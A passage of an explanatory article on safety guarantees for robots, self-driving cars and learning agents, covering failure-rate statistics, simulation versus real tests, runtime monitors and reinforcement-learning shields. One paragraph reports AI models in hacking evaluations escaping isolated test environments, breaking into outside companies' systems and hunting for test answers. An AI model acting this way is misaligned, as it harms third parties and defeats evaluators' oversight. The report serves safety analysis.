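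If the solver finds an obstacle arrangement in which the mission violates its requirements, it returns the arrangement and the flight path as a counterexample. If it proves that no such arrangement exists, the mission meets its requirements in every arrangement within the bounds. For example, three identical obstacles can be placed on a grid of 4,000 positions in more than ten billion ways, and a single proof could cover them all without assuming that untested arrangements behave like tested ones.

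The drawback is that the solver's model of the world is much simpler than CARLA's. The drone moves in discrete steps, and the model tracks little more than its position, battery, mission stage, and the obstacles and limits around it.

### Why coverage is not a failure rate

A coverage score gives common and rare situations equal weight. Suppose the stopping robot's makers list ten situations and run the same number of tests in each. A well-lit corridor accounts for 91 percent of the robot's encounters with people, and the other nine situations account for 1 percent each. If the robot always fails in one of the rare situations and never elsewhere, it fails in 10 percent of the tests and 1 percent of real encounters. If it always fails in the corridor and never elsewhere, it still fails in 10 percent of the tests, but in 91 percent of real encounters.

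The makers can correct for this if they know how common each situation is. They multiply the failure rate in each situation by that situation's share of real encounters, then add up the results. Spreading the tests evenly helps because it gives them some data on every listed situation. But the total leaves out any unlisted situation. If nobody thought to list a child behind a trolley, the robot could pass every test with full coverage and still hit a child in that position.

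### The rule of three

A more direct way to estimate a failure rate is to use the system normally and count its failures. Often there are none, which still provides some information. If each encounter independently has the same unknown chance p of a failure, the chance of n encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is large, a long clean record would be a remarkable coincidence. Statisticians usually reject any value of p that would give such a record less than a 5 percent chance. The largest value that remains satisfies

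(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if the robot stops correctly in all of 300 encounters, its makers can say with 95 percent confidence that it fails less than 1 percent of the time. To show at the same confidence that it fails less than once in a million encounters, they would need three million encounters without a failure. When there are few tests, the exact formula is more accurate. After eight tests without a failure, for example, it gives an upper limit of 31 percent on the failure rate.

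The rule of three also applies to hours or miles. Alexander and colleagues write that testing alone cannot support a claim of less than one dangerous software failure per 10,000 hours. By this rule, even that claim requires 30,000 hours without a failure, or nearly three and a half years of continuous running. A manufacturer can collect the hours faster by running many machines at once.

The trials also have to be independent and representative of real use. Running the same simulated test a thousand times provides no more evidence than running it once. A thousand tests chosen for coverage aren't representative, because they include rare situations far more often than the robot would meet them.

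### Road deaths and robotaxis

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). About 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. A company would need to drive its cars about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that they cause deaths no more often than this. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

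Even a safer fleet would probably fail this test. If its true death rate were 20 percent below the human rate, it would average 2.4 deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 9 percent chance of having none. Showing that a fleet is slightly safer than human drivers therefore takes far more driving.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. If a fleet drove that far with no deaths, one could be 95 percent confident that its death rate was below about 1.11 per 100 million miles. A single death would raise that upper limit to about 1.75.

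More frequent events provide stronger evidence. Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 percent, which implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,025. With that many crashes, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, although the result also depends on how Waymo estimated the human rate. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of about 50 million Waymo miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

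Fewer injuries suggest fewer deaths, but the two rates need not fall by the same proportion. A car could avoid most minor collisions and still have a rare fault that causes a fatal one at high speed. Waymo also reports 95 percent fewer crashes that cause serious injury or worse. This makes such a fault less likely, but the figure combines deaths with injuries that people survive.

Mileage figures also describe past driving, so a company that changes its driving software can no longer assume that the old failure rate applies. The new version may be safer overall and still have a fault that the old one lacked. Strictly, the rule of three would require the company to start counting again from zero. An earlier update from Waymo (2026) gives a total of just over 220 million miles through March, so the fleet covered roughly 50 million miles in the next three months. At that pace, 275 million miles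 would take more than 16 months. In practice, engineers may argue that a small update leaves most of the earlier evidence valid, but they would have to base that argument on what they changed, not on mileage alone.

Changes in traffic raise the same problem. Waymo's total comes from Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area, where snow is rare or absent, so it provides little evidence about driving in a snowy city. The amount of driving also varies widely between these places, and Atlanta accounts for only 8.6 million miles. Even with no deaths there, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 35 deaths per 100 million miles in Atlanta, about 32 times the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

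### Finding rare failures faster

Simulation can supply millions of miles quickly, but most of them are uneventful. Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulation, then corrects the results for that change.

Suppose the stopping robot meets a child behind a trolley in 1 of every 10,000 encounters and fails in a tenth of those cases. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 100,000. An ordinary simulation would need about five million encounters to produce 50 failures.

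With importance sampling, the testers put a child behind a trolley in half of all simulated encounters, 5,000 times as often as in reality. The robot fails in about 50 of 1,000 simulated encounters. Each failure therefore counts as 1/5,000 of a failure, which gives 50/5,000 = 0.01 failures per 1,000 encounters, or 1 in 100,000. The testers get the correct rate from 1,000 runs instead of five million.

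The method relies on knowing how common the dangerous situation is. If children stand behind trolleys ten times as often as the testers think, the true failure rate is about ten times their estimate.

It can also miss a danger that the testers didn't anticipate. Suppose the robot also fails whenever someone carries a mirror past it, which happens in 1 of every 2,000 encounters. The new simulation includes mirrors only half as often, because half its runs are devoted to trolleys, so 1,000 runs have a 78 percent chance of including no mirror. In that case, the testers would still estimate a failure rate of about 1 in 100,000, when the true rate is about 50 times as high.

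A related method, splitting, breaks a rare failure into less rare stages. Suppose the robot comes within a metre of a person in 1 percent of runs. The testers save the simulation at those moments and restart it many times from each, with different random events. If 5 percent of the restarted runs bring the robot within 20 centimetres, and 2 percent of runs restarted from there end in a collision, the overall chance of a collision is 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.02, or 1 in 100,000. Splitting works best for failures that develop gradually, and helps much less if the camera suddenly misses someone standing in front of the robot.

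Testers who only want to find failures can use an automatic search. The search scores each run by how close it came to an accident, for example by the shortest distance between a robot and a person. It then makes small changes to the runs that came closest and keeps any change that reduces the distance. This can find a collision much sooner than random testing.

A search doesn't show how often such a collision would occur in normal use. It also tends to return to the kinds of danger that its score measures. Alexander and colleagues point out that testers don't always know which situations will be difficult for a system, so they want tests to cover a variety of situations as well. Proma and Alexander add that a search guided by the severity of failures makes it hard to argue that the testing was thorough. If the search stops finding failures, the system may be safe, or the search may be stuck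 among similar situations.

Testers can combine these methods by using a search to find several kinds of failure and importance sampling to estimate how often each one occurs. The estimated rates are for the simulated robot, and they apply to the real one only if the simulator reproduces the conditions that make the real robot fail.

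## Where verified systems fail outside their models

Some researchers have measured the gap between a system and its model by checking the same system in several ways, and others have looked for faults in verified software.

### One handover, checked three ways

In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016), Webster, Western and colleagues studied BERT2, the handover robot that Araiza-Illan and colleagues had tested in simulation. The robot checks a person's gaze, hand position and pull before letting go. The team set a target of 95 percent successful handovers for a factory and 60 percent for a research laboratory.

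One study of robot handovers began with a model for PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. The study had no measurements of the sensors, so the model used a guess that each one would be right 95 percent of the time. PRISM calculated a success rate of 99.9995 percent. The robot's real control code was then run in a simulator, where only 80 of 100 handovers succeeded. In the other 20, the simulated robot dropped the object, a possibility that the PRISM model didn't include.

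The real gripper dropped the object in 3 of 100 trials. Ten volunteers then each did ten handovers with the real robot, and 88 of the 100 succeeded. The robot dropped the object twice, failed to detect the person's pull seven times, and lost track of the object's position three times.

The PRISM model was therefore too optimistic and the simulator too pessimistic. The team corrected the simulator by improving its estimates of weights and materials, making its motion tracking fail at the measured rate, and letting the simulated person pull more gently.

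Correcting the PRISM model took longer. Adding the measured sensor errors barely changed the result, because the model let each sensor take repeated, independent readings for up to 100 seconds, so one bad reading hardly mattered. But the measured error rates were per handover, not per reading. When the team limited each sensor to one reading per handover, the result fell to 90 percent.

| Check | Successful handovers |
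|---|---|
| PRISM, guessed sensor errors | 99.9995% |
| Simulation, original settings | 80% |
| Real robot | 88% |
| Simulation, corrected | 87.8% |
| PRISM, measured sensor errors | 99.9995% |
| PRISM, one reading per sensor | 90.0% |
| PRISM, dropped objects added | 88.2% |
| PRISM, software crash added | 88.0% |

The crash in the last row happened in simulation, in one of the 500 corrected runs. The robot's program failed because its motion planner took too long to respond, and nobody had written code to handle that. The real robot never crashed this way, but if the crash happens once in 500 handovers on average, 100 trials have an 82 percent chance of missing it.

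The close agreement at the end is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team had adjusted both models to fit the same 100 handovers. A sample of that size is also compatible with a true success rate from about 80 to 93 percent. That range is narrow enough to conclude that the robot meets the laboratory target and misses the factory one, at least with people like these volunteers. Eight of the ten had worked or studied in robotics, and all practised until they had succeeded three times in a row.

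The methods still gave different results for other requirements, including that the robot must hand over the object if the person is ready. The robot met this requirement in all 446 simulated cases where it applied, but in only 88 of 98 real ones. In the simulator's checker, "ready" meant that the sensors reported the person as ready, so a sensor error could never count as a failure.

Another requirement limited the speed of the robot's hand when it was within 10 centimetres of a person. The robot and person never came that close in 500 simulated runs, but they did in at least 90 of 100 real runs. The PRISM model did not represent distance, so the team could not state the requirement in it.

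The trials also didn't show what the real robot does when a person isn't ready, because every volunteer was ready. PRISM confirmed that the robot would not let go in that case, but this is close to a vacuous pass because the person in the model always looked, reached and pulled correctly when the time came.

### A simulated car and a real one

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, compared simulated and real tests of a self-driving car. They built a detailed digital copy of a test track in California and simulated a right turn at a junction where a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and then continues. They varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasted. The car's centre had to stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian's.

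The car broke this requirement in 2 percent of 1,294 simulated tests. The researchers chose seven of the tests to repeat on a track with a real car and a dummy on a moving platform. Two had been unsafe in simulation, three safe but similar to unsafe ones, and two comfortably safe.

| Result in simulation | Runs on the track | Same result on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 (62.5%) |
| Safe | 15 | 14 (93.3%) |

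One of the five unsafe runs was a collision. The simulator was useful for finding dangerous tests, since choosing at random from a set with so few failures would probably have wasted most of the day on the track. Eight people took about four hours to set up, and around 25 runs took another four.

The percentages are rough. The eight unsafe runs were repeats of only two tests, and even if the runs were independent, the true recurrence rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 90%.

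The simulator was much worse at predicting how close the car would come. In the only run that was safe in simulation but unsafe on the track, the smallest distance was 5.85 metres in the simulator and 1.94 metres in reality. One test that the researchers had classed as comfortably safe had a simulated distance of less than 5.85 metres. Results also varied widely when a test was repeated on the track, from 3.4 to 14.4 metres in one case.

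Some of this variation came from imprecise timing of the dummy. To remove it, Fremont and colleagues measured the dummy's actual movements in four track runs with accurate position data, then simulated each run again five times. They calculated the worst mismatch between the real and simulated paths, using a measure that combines errors in position and timing. The mismatch averaged between 5 and 11 metres or seconds, while repeated simulations of the same run differed by only 1 to 4 on the same measure.

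A reliable limit on this mismatch would let a guarantee carry over from the simulator to the road. If the error were entirely in the car's position and never exceeded half a metre, a simulated distance of more than 3 metres would guarantee a real distance of more than 2.5. With an error of 5 metres, the simulated distance would have to exceed 7.5 metres to guarantee the same real distance, and none of the seven tests reached 6. The researchers concluded that their simulator was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

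The mismatch between the simulator and the car had several suspected causes, including a slight slope that the simulator may have modelled imprecisely. The car's software dated from January 2019, so the measurements may not apply to current vehicles or simulators. The method of measuring the mismatch applies to any simulator, though, and the results show that a simulator can predict most outcomes correctly and still be too inaccurate for a proof.

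### Requirements that the hardware could not meet

In both of these studies, a model turned out to be wrong about the real world. A requirement can also turn out to be one that the machine has no way of meeting. *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal* (Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues, 2022) studies a robot arm for removing spent rocket motors from orbit. A camera scans the motor's nozzle, a program chooses where to grip it, and the arm grips it and pulls it closer.

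The team wrote 20 requirements. They used the verifier Dafny to prove some of them for a model of the program that chooses the grip, and used monitors to check others in recordings of the arm at work. In simulation, the arm met all the requirements they checked. On a physical test rig, it broke two of them:

| Requirement | Why the real arm broke it | Revised requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Pull the motor 0.3 to 0.5 metres | A safety mode limited the arm's movement | 0.2 to 0.5 metres |
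| Grip with a force of 180 newtons | 180 newtons was the gripper's maximum, and it could not always reach it | 100 to 180 newtons |

The Dafny proof was unaffected, because it covered only the choice of grip and contained no forces.

Changing the requirements was reasonable if the original numbers were arbitrary, but meeting a requirement that was adjusted to fit the hardware provides less independent evidence of safety. The team chose the new force limits by experiment. In a separate test, they reduced the force to 40 newtons, and the motor slipped out of the gripper. The monitors detected this, which suggests that they would detect a severe loss of force. Whether 100 newtons is enough in orbit depends on how the debris moves.

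The team could not answer that question with the simulator or the test rig, because both kept the motor still until the arm touched it. The team met one requirement, that the motor be motionless before contact, by never setting it in motion. They acknowledge that a deployed system would need some way to check that the motor is still.

### Bugs in software with a proof

Computer networks are more orderly than roads or orbits because people designed and documented them, but verified software can still fail when its designers misunderstand how the network behaves. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research systems, all with computer-checked proofs, that keep copies of data consistent across several computers.

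The researchers found 16 bugs. Each one involved a false assumption:

| What the developers got wrong | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | 5 | A server expected one read operation to return a client's whole request, and crashed when it got only part |
| Disk storage | 3 | A server deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Limits on resources | 3 | A server ran out of memory for nested function calls when another had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind |
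| The specification | 2 | A specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
| The verification tools | 3 | A tool reported success after the program that searches for proofs had crashed |

The 11 bugs in the first three rows are examples of the model gap. Most were in a thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. The memory failure is more striking because it happened in code generated from the verified program. The proof was correct, but its model had unlimited memory.

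The two specification bugs belong to the requirement gap, while the tool bugs reopened the evaluation gap. To demonstrate one of the specification bugs, Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable a server's protection against repeated requests, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had never meant to prove that the server prevented repeats.

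The proofs did seem to achieve their main purpose. The researchers searched for more than eight months and found no mistakes in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers agree on their data. Users and developers had reported 12 protocol bugs in a single year in four widely used systems without proofs, though the counts are not directly comparable because those systems are larger and have far more users to notice bugs. Still, protocols are notoriously hard to get right, so the lack of mistakes in the verified ones is good evidence that proofs prevent errors within the model.

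Nearly all of the bugs in the study were at the boundary between the verified program and everything else, in components that usually had only a few hundred lines of code. This suggests looking there for the remaining errors. The researchers built a set of tests aimed at that boundary, which detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

### The argument that nobody can certify the gap closed

Each of these teams narrowed the gap by correcting a model, a requirement or a piece of software. It is natural to ask whether enough corrections would eventually allow someone to certify that the gap is closed. Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open, changing world this is generally impossible. They draw on the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith, who argued in 1985 that proving a program correct within a model cannot establish that the model represents the world adequately. Their argument has four premises:

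1. Every model leaves something out, because a model of everything would be impossible to check.
2. An omission matters only if it is relevant, meaning that it could affect whether the system behaves acceptably. To certify the gap closed, someone therefore has to show that nothing relevant is missing.
3. Nobody can list everything relevant in advance. A proof uses only what is in the model, and adding more detail raises the same question about the larger model. Testing in the real world misses conditions that are too rare, slow, costly or dangerous to try, as well as those nobody has thought of.
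4. The world changes, so even a complete list would go out of date. Releasing the system can itself cause a change. Once people learn that the stopping robot always stops, for example, they may start stepping out closer in front of it.

If all four are true, no check before release can certify that the model includes everything that will matter afterwards. The same applies to a model that a neural network learned from data, because someone still has to check that model against the world.

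The conclusion concerns what people can certify, so a particular model may include everything relevant even though nobody can prove it. If "certify" means "prove", the conclusion is hard to dispute, but it also applies to bridges and medicines, which people reasonably trust. If it means "give good grounds for confidence", the argument doesn't show that certification is impossible. Krentsel and colleagues recommend building that confidence by continually narrowing the gap, using evidence from deployed systems.

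Two examples come from tests of language models' hacking skills. In July 2026, an OpenAI model was taking such a test in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. It exploited a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied the environment with code packages, reached the internet, and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. Anthropic had a similar problem in three of 141,006 test runs. Because a partner had set up the environment incorrectly, Claude models got into real systems belonging to three organisations and treated them as part of the exercise.

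These examples support the argument to different degrees. Everyone involved knew that isolation was relevant, and in Anthropic's case a check of the network settings could have shown that it was missing. The OpenAI case better supports the premise about relevance, because the testers could not have listed a flaw that nobody had yet discovered.

### Are some domains closed enough?

One objection is that some systems operate in worlds small and stable enough to describe completely, which would contradict the premises that nobody can list what is relevant and that the world changes. Krentsel and colleagues accept this objection for narrow claims, such as the arithmetic of an 8-bit adder, and for checking a mathematical proof, where only the rules of the formal system matter.

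Digital chips are also a partial exception. An instruction set defines what a processor must do, so designers can model the processor's logic very precisely, but the model leaves out manufacturing defects.

Engineers can make other domains more closed by restricting them. If a robot works behind a locked fence, they don't need to model children or dogs. The safety claim then depends on the fence, which is much easier to inspect than the behaviour of everyone who might walk past. This is a good strategy for factories and warehouses, but it helps little with a car on public roads, because the maker's list of permitted roads and weather does not control what other people do there.

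### Do the bounds have to be accurate?

A second reply is that an inaccurate model can still support a sound guarantee if it errs on the side of caution. A proof that assumes weak brakes also covers a wet floor, worn tyres and any other cause of weak braking, including causes nobody has considered. This challenges the premise about listing what is relevant, because a single limit can cover many unlisted conditions.

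The robot in the earlier braking example needed 0.41 metres of clear space if its brakes could always achieve 2 m/s². Assuming only 1 m/s² raises this to 0.71 metres, and assuming 0.5 m/s² raises it to 1.32 metres. Each lower assumption covers more kinds of floor, but the robot can use fewer narrow corridors.

The same approach would have helped in the OpenAI case. According to Krentsel and colleagues, blocking outgoing network traffic and access to real passwords and keys would have contained the July 2026 incidents, even if nobody had known about the flaw.

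This is the strongest of the replies, but the limit is itself a claim about the world and could be wrong. If the robot meets ice on which it can brake at only 0.3 m/s², even the most cautious of the three assumptions is false. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) makes the same point about spacecraft controllers with proven safe regions. The guarantee depends on the assumed equations of motion, limits on outside disturbances, and what the thrusters or motors can do. A navigation program's estimate of its own uncertainty does not supply the limit on disturbances that the proof needs.

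A limit also covers only the quantity it refers to. An assumption about braking doesn't protect a child the camera misses, because the robot never brakes. Someone has to realise that detection can fail before setting a limit on it, so a smaller version of the problem of listing what is relevant remains.

### Can disagreement reveal what is missing?

The handover study suggests another reply. Simulation showed that the robot might drop things, tests with volunteers showed that people pull gently, and further simulation exposed a crash that the volunteers never saw. Nobody had to list these problems in advance, because they appeared when the methods' results differed. This is also evidence against the premise about relevance, because people discovered relevant omissions before release without having thought of them first.

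Comparing verification methods works well for finding errors, but agreement between them doesn't show that none are left. The original simulator in the handover study had two errors that partly cancelled out. It made the robot drop things too often, and it left out the sensor failures that caused most of the real problems. If the team had corrected only the dropping, the success rate would have been about 97 percent in the simulator and almost 100 percent in the PRISM model. Both would have met the factory's 95 percent target, which the real robot missed.

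Webster and colleagues suggest that engineers can rely on the lowest figure when methods continue to disagree. If three methods put reliability at 92, 98 and 93 percent, for instance, all three support a claim of at least 92 percent. As the 97 percent example shows, this is safe only if at least one method does not overestimate reliability, and engineers cannot tell from the figures alone whether that condition holds.

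Methods are most likely to share an error when the same people build them from the same assumptions. The debris simulator and test rig both kept the rocket motor still, so comparing them could not reveal what happens when it tumbles. Krentsel and colleagues give a similar warning about adding AI agents to review software. If every reviewer works from the same description of the world, extra reviews may catch more mistakes in the program but provide no new evidence about whether the description is accurate. A comparison is more informative when one method uses the real machine, preferably with people who did not help build the model.

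## Keeping a guarantee while an agent learns or adapts

Even an accurate model of an agent goes out of date if the agent keeps learning, because learning changes the agent's policy, the rule that determines its action in each situation.

Changing one number in the network is enough to break the guarantee for the robot that keeps to the middle of a corridor. The network steers with u = −x/2. Suppose further training strengthens the correction to −2.2x. The next position is then x − 2.2x = −1.2x, so each step takes the robot across the centre line and leaves it 20% further away. If it starts 1 metre from the centre line, it hits a wall on the ninth step. The original proof is still correct, but it applies only to the network the robot used before this training.

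A guarantee can also lapse while the policy stays the same, because the world stops matching the environment model. Researchers have four main ways of protecting a guarantee, which withstand different changes:

| Approach | If the agent changes | If the world changes |
|---|---|---|
| Guard the agent with a fixed, verified component | Holds for any policy | Holds only while the world fits the component's model |
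| Prove the property again after each update | Lapses until the new proof is finished | Holds only while the world fits the model |
| Prove that the learning procedure outputs only safe policies | Holds for every policy it can output | Holds only while the world fits the model |
| Calculate error limits from past data | Holds unless people react to the new policy | Lapses until someone supplies new data |

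### Monitors and fallback controllers

A runtime monitor is a program that watches a running system and reports or reacts when the system breaks a formal condition. *Runtime Verification Based on Executable Models* (2013) describes the task as checking whether one concrete execution belongs to the set of valid executions. Unlike a tester, a monitor doesn't choose the inputs. Farrell and colleagues describe a case study in which a monitor in a simulated warehouse checked the distance between an overhead robot and a human worker.

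A monitor that only reports violations may report one too late to prevent a collision. Engineers therefore often pair it with a fallback controller, a simple verified program that takes over before the system reaches a state from which it can't recover. Seto and colleagues described such a design, called Simplex, in 1998.

The robot in the earlier braking example, which needs 0.41 metres of clear space before it may accelerate, could use a monitor to switch between two controllers. While the robot has more than 0.41 metres, a learned controller can choose any action within the robot's normal limits. Otherwise, the monitor switches to a program that brakes. The safety proof covers the switch and the braking, so the learned controller could change after every decision without affecting the proof.

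The guarantee depends on having a fallback that is safe wherever the agent switches to it. A ground robot can simply stop, but an aeroplane can't stop in flight and would need a verified manoeuvre instead. A barrier function can mark the boundary at which to switch.

### Checking whether the world still fits the model

The braking proof assumes that the brakes can always achieve 2 m/s², and a fallback controller does not help if they can't. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes ModelPlex, a method that uses a hybrid-system proof to derive a test of whether the machine's observed motion still fits the model.

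The test checks whether a run of the model could start at the state in one sensor reading and end at the state in the next. The model contains differential equations, which would be hard to analyse while driving, so ModelPlex reduces the test beforehand to arithmetic on the two readings. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) explains that this reduction is a computer-checked proof, and extends the method to systems that can't observe their whole state. The safety proof applies to the real machine as long as the readings pass the test.

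If the example robot brakes for 0.1 seconds from 1 metre per second, every run of the model ends at 0.8 metres per second or less. If the next reading is 0.9 metres per second, no run of the model fits it, so either the floor is slippery or something is wrong with the robot.

ModelPlex detects a change in the world but can't guarantee safety after one, because the alarm may come too late. If the robot began braking 0.3 metres from a wall and can decelerate at only 1 m/s², it will hit the wall despite the warning. If the alarm comes during a routine stop in an open space, though, the robot can switch to a more cautious assumption about its brakes.

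### Building a shield

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. The agent has to try actions to discover their effects, so it can cause accidents during training as well as afterwards. A shield is a component that blocks or replaces any action that, according to a model, could break a safety property.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) build a shield from a safety property and a coarse model of the environment. They treat the problem as a game in which the environment chooses each observation and the agent chooses each action. The algorithm marks every state that breaks the property, then repeatedly marks any state from which the environment can force the game into a marked state, until it finds no more. In the remaining states, the shield allows only actions that cannot lead to a marked state.

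One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of maximum inflow could fill the tank. It also keeps an open valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because 3 litres could drain away before a closed valve can open again. Within these limits, the agent can learn how to use the least energy.

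The shield can either give the agent a list of permitted actions or replace any forbidden action the agent chooses. Replacement also works with an agent that has finished training. But the agent may never learn to avoid forbidden actions, so the shield has to stay on.

In one experiment, a simulated car learned to drive around a block. With a shield, which took two seconds to compute, the car never hit a wall and learned faster than an unshielded car. The unshielded car was still crashing when the simulation ended.

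The guarantee holds for any policy the agent learns, but it depends on the model of the environment. If a new pump delivers 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could add 9 litres and overflow the tank. The guarantee no longer applies once an observation contradicts the model, because Alshiekh and colleagues require the shield to work only in environments that fit the model.

### Shields that allow some risk

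A shield that blocks every action with any chance of an accident might leave the agent with nothing useful to do. Probabilistic shields instead allow actions whose risk is below a threshold.

Suppose a shield allows any action that has less than a 0.05 chance of causing a crash according to its model. If a shortcut's risk is 0.02 in the model but 0.06 in reality, the shield allows it even though the true risk is above the threshold.

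Small risks also add up, even if the model is right. If each decision has an independent 2 percent chance of a crash, the chance of at least one crash in 100 decisions is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems. Its model gives each probability a range instead of a single estimate, and the shield uses the worst value in that range. If the robot crashes in 2 of 100 trials of the shortcut, the estimate is 0.02, but a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.002 to 0.07. The shield uses 0.07 and blocks the shortcut. After 20 crashes in 1,000 trials, the interval is about 0.012 to 0.031, so the shield would allow the shortcut.

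The shield keeps a risk budget for the whole run so that small risks don't add up to a large one. Suppose the total chance of a crash must stay below 0.05. After the robot survives one action with a 0.02 risk, its remaining budget is (0.05 − 0.02)/0.98, or about 0.031. After a second such action, the budget is about 0.011, so the shield blocks a third.

The researchers tested this on small simulated tasks, including a version of Pacman. When data were scarce, shields based on single estimates often missed the required safety level, though they often earned high rewards. The robust shields met the requirement but earned less until they had more data, and with very few samples no valid shield existed. Each test used only 15 episodes, repeated with three random seeds, so the proof is stronger evidence of safety than the experiments are.

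### A shield that learns with the agent

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues collect their data before the agent starts learning. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) instead update the shield during training. They assume that engineers know which states can follow each action, but not how likely each one is. The program estimates these probabilities from the agent's experience and rebuilds the shield every 1,000 episodes.

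The shield normally allows an action if the agent can then keep the risk of an accident at or below 0.05 for the next 100 steps. One test rewards the agent for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well without falling in. The table shows average results for the final policies over 100 training runs:

| Protection | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Adaptive shield, looking 6 steps ahead | 24.61 | 47.1% |
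| Adaptive shield, 50 steps | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| Adaptive shield, 100 steps | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| Adaptive shield, 200 steps | 1.24 | 1.5% |
| Shield with the true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |

The adaptive shield made the agent much safer but greatly reduced its reward. With a 100-step lookahead, it was about as safe as the shield that used the true probabilities but earned less than half the reward. Most of that loss came from not knowing the probabilities.

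The shield's lookahead can matter more than its threshold. In another test, the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding but riskier one, each 100 steps long. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the risky road and 40.1 percent of episodes were unsafe. No episodes were unsafe with a lookahead of 100 steps.

The threshold also does not strictly limit accidents, because when no action meets it, the shield allows any action whose risk is within 0.01 of the lowest available risk. In an aircraft collision test, the shield relied mostly on this rule, and 8.3 percent of episodes were unsafe.

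During training, the agent takes one action in 20 at random, ignoring the shield. Brorholt and colleagues allow this because a shield based on little data may block so many actions that the agent never collects the data needed to correct the shield. The adaptive shield can therefore reduce accidents during training but not rule them out.

The method also assumes that the probabilities never change. Suppose the shortcut causes 20 crashes in 1,000 trials, then becomes more dangerous and causes 6 in the next 100. The combined estimate is only 0.024, so the shield would keep allowing an action whose true risk is now 0.06. Discarding old data would help the shield react sooner, but would also widen the uncertainty and make the shield more restrictive.

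### Proving the property again after each update

If engineers update an agent once a month, they can keep the old version running until they have verified the new one. The question is how much of the old proof they can reuse.

Take the claim that the two-neuron network's output is at most 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. The verifier proved this by splitting the inputs at x = 0. Suppose an update changes the network to

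y = 1.1 ReLU(x) + 0.9 ReLU(−x)

Without a split, interval bounds give a maximum of 2, as before. If the verifier starts with the old split, it finds a maximum of 0.9 on one side and 1.1 on the other, which proves the claim. The verifier reuses only the split and recalculates the bounds, so it would still detect if the update had made the claim false.

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) automates this in a tool called IVAN. IVAN saves the tree of splits from the first proof, removes the splits that helped little, and starts the new proof from what remains. In the best case, this cut the time from 75.5 seconds to 1.7, a factor of 43. The average speed-up on image classifiers was 2.4 times.

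The time saved depends on how much the network changes. The table gives the range of overall speed-ups across five image networks. A value below 1 means reusing the old proof was slower than starting again.

| Change to the network | Speed compared with starting again |
|---|---|
| Rounding weights to 16-bit integers | 1.87 to 4.43 times |
| Rounding weights to 8-bit integers | 1.25 to 2.02 times |
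| Random 2% change to every weight | 1.29 to 1.97 times |
| Random 5% change | 0.57 to 1.57 times |
| Random 10% change | 0.57 to 1.05 times |

With 10 percent changes, reuse was slower for four of the five networks, because splits that suited the old network no longer suited the new one. Ugare and colleagues note that even the 2 percent change alters a network more than common updates such as rounding or fine-tuning do. An agent that learns a substantially new skill may change more.

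Verifiers can also save time when they check many properties of the same network. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) records combinations of active and inactive neurons that the verifier has already ruled out. These combinations stay ruled out for any narrower version of the same question. Reusing them made verification up to 1.9 times as fast.

Another method saves a region of middle-layer values that the verifier has already proved safe. If a later query produces only values inside that region, the verifier can skip the remaining layers. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* that an existing version of this method ran up to 1.91 times as fast as ordinary verification on some networks and up to 14 percent slower on others. It fails when different queries leave different neurons uncertain,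 because a region wide enough to cover all the queries is too loose for the verifier to prove safe. Their own tool tries 200 sample queries first and skips reuse if it is unlikely to save time. It was 1.13 times as fast as the existing version on average.

These savings help with occasional updates, but an agent in training may update its network a million times. Even at one second per proof, checking every version would take more than 11 days.

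### Proving that every update is safe

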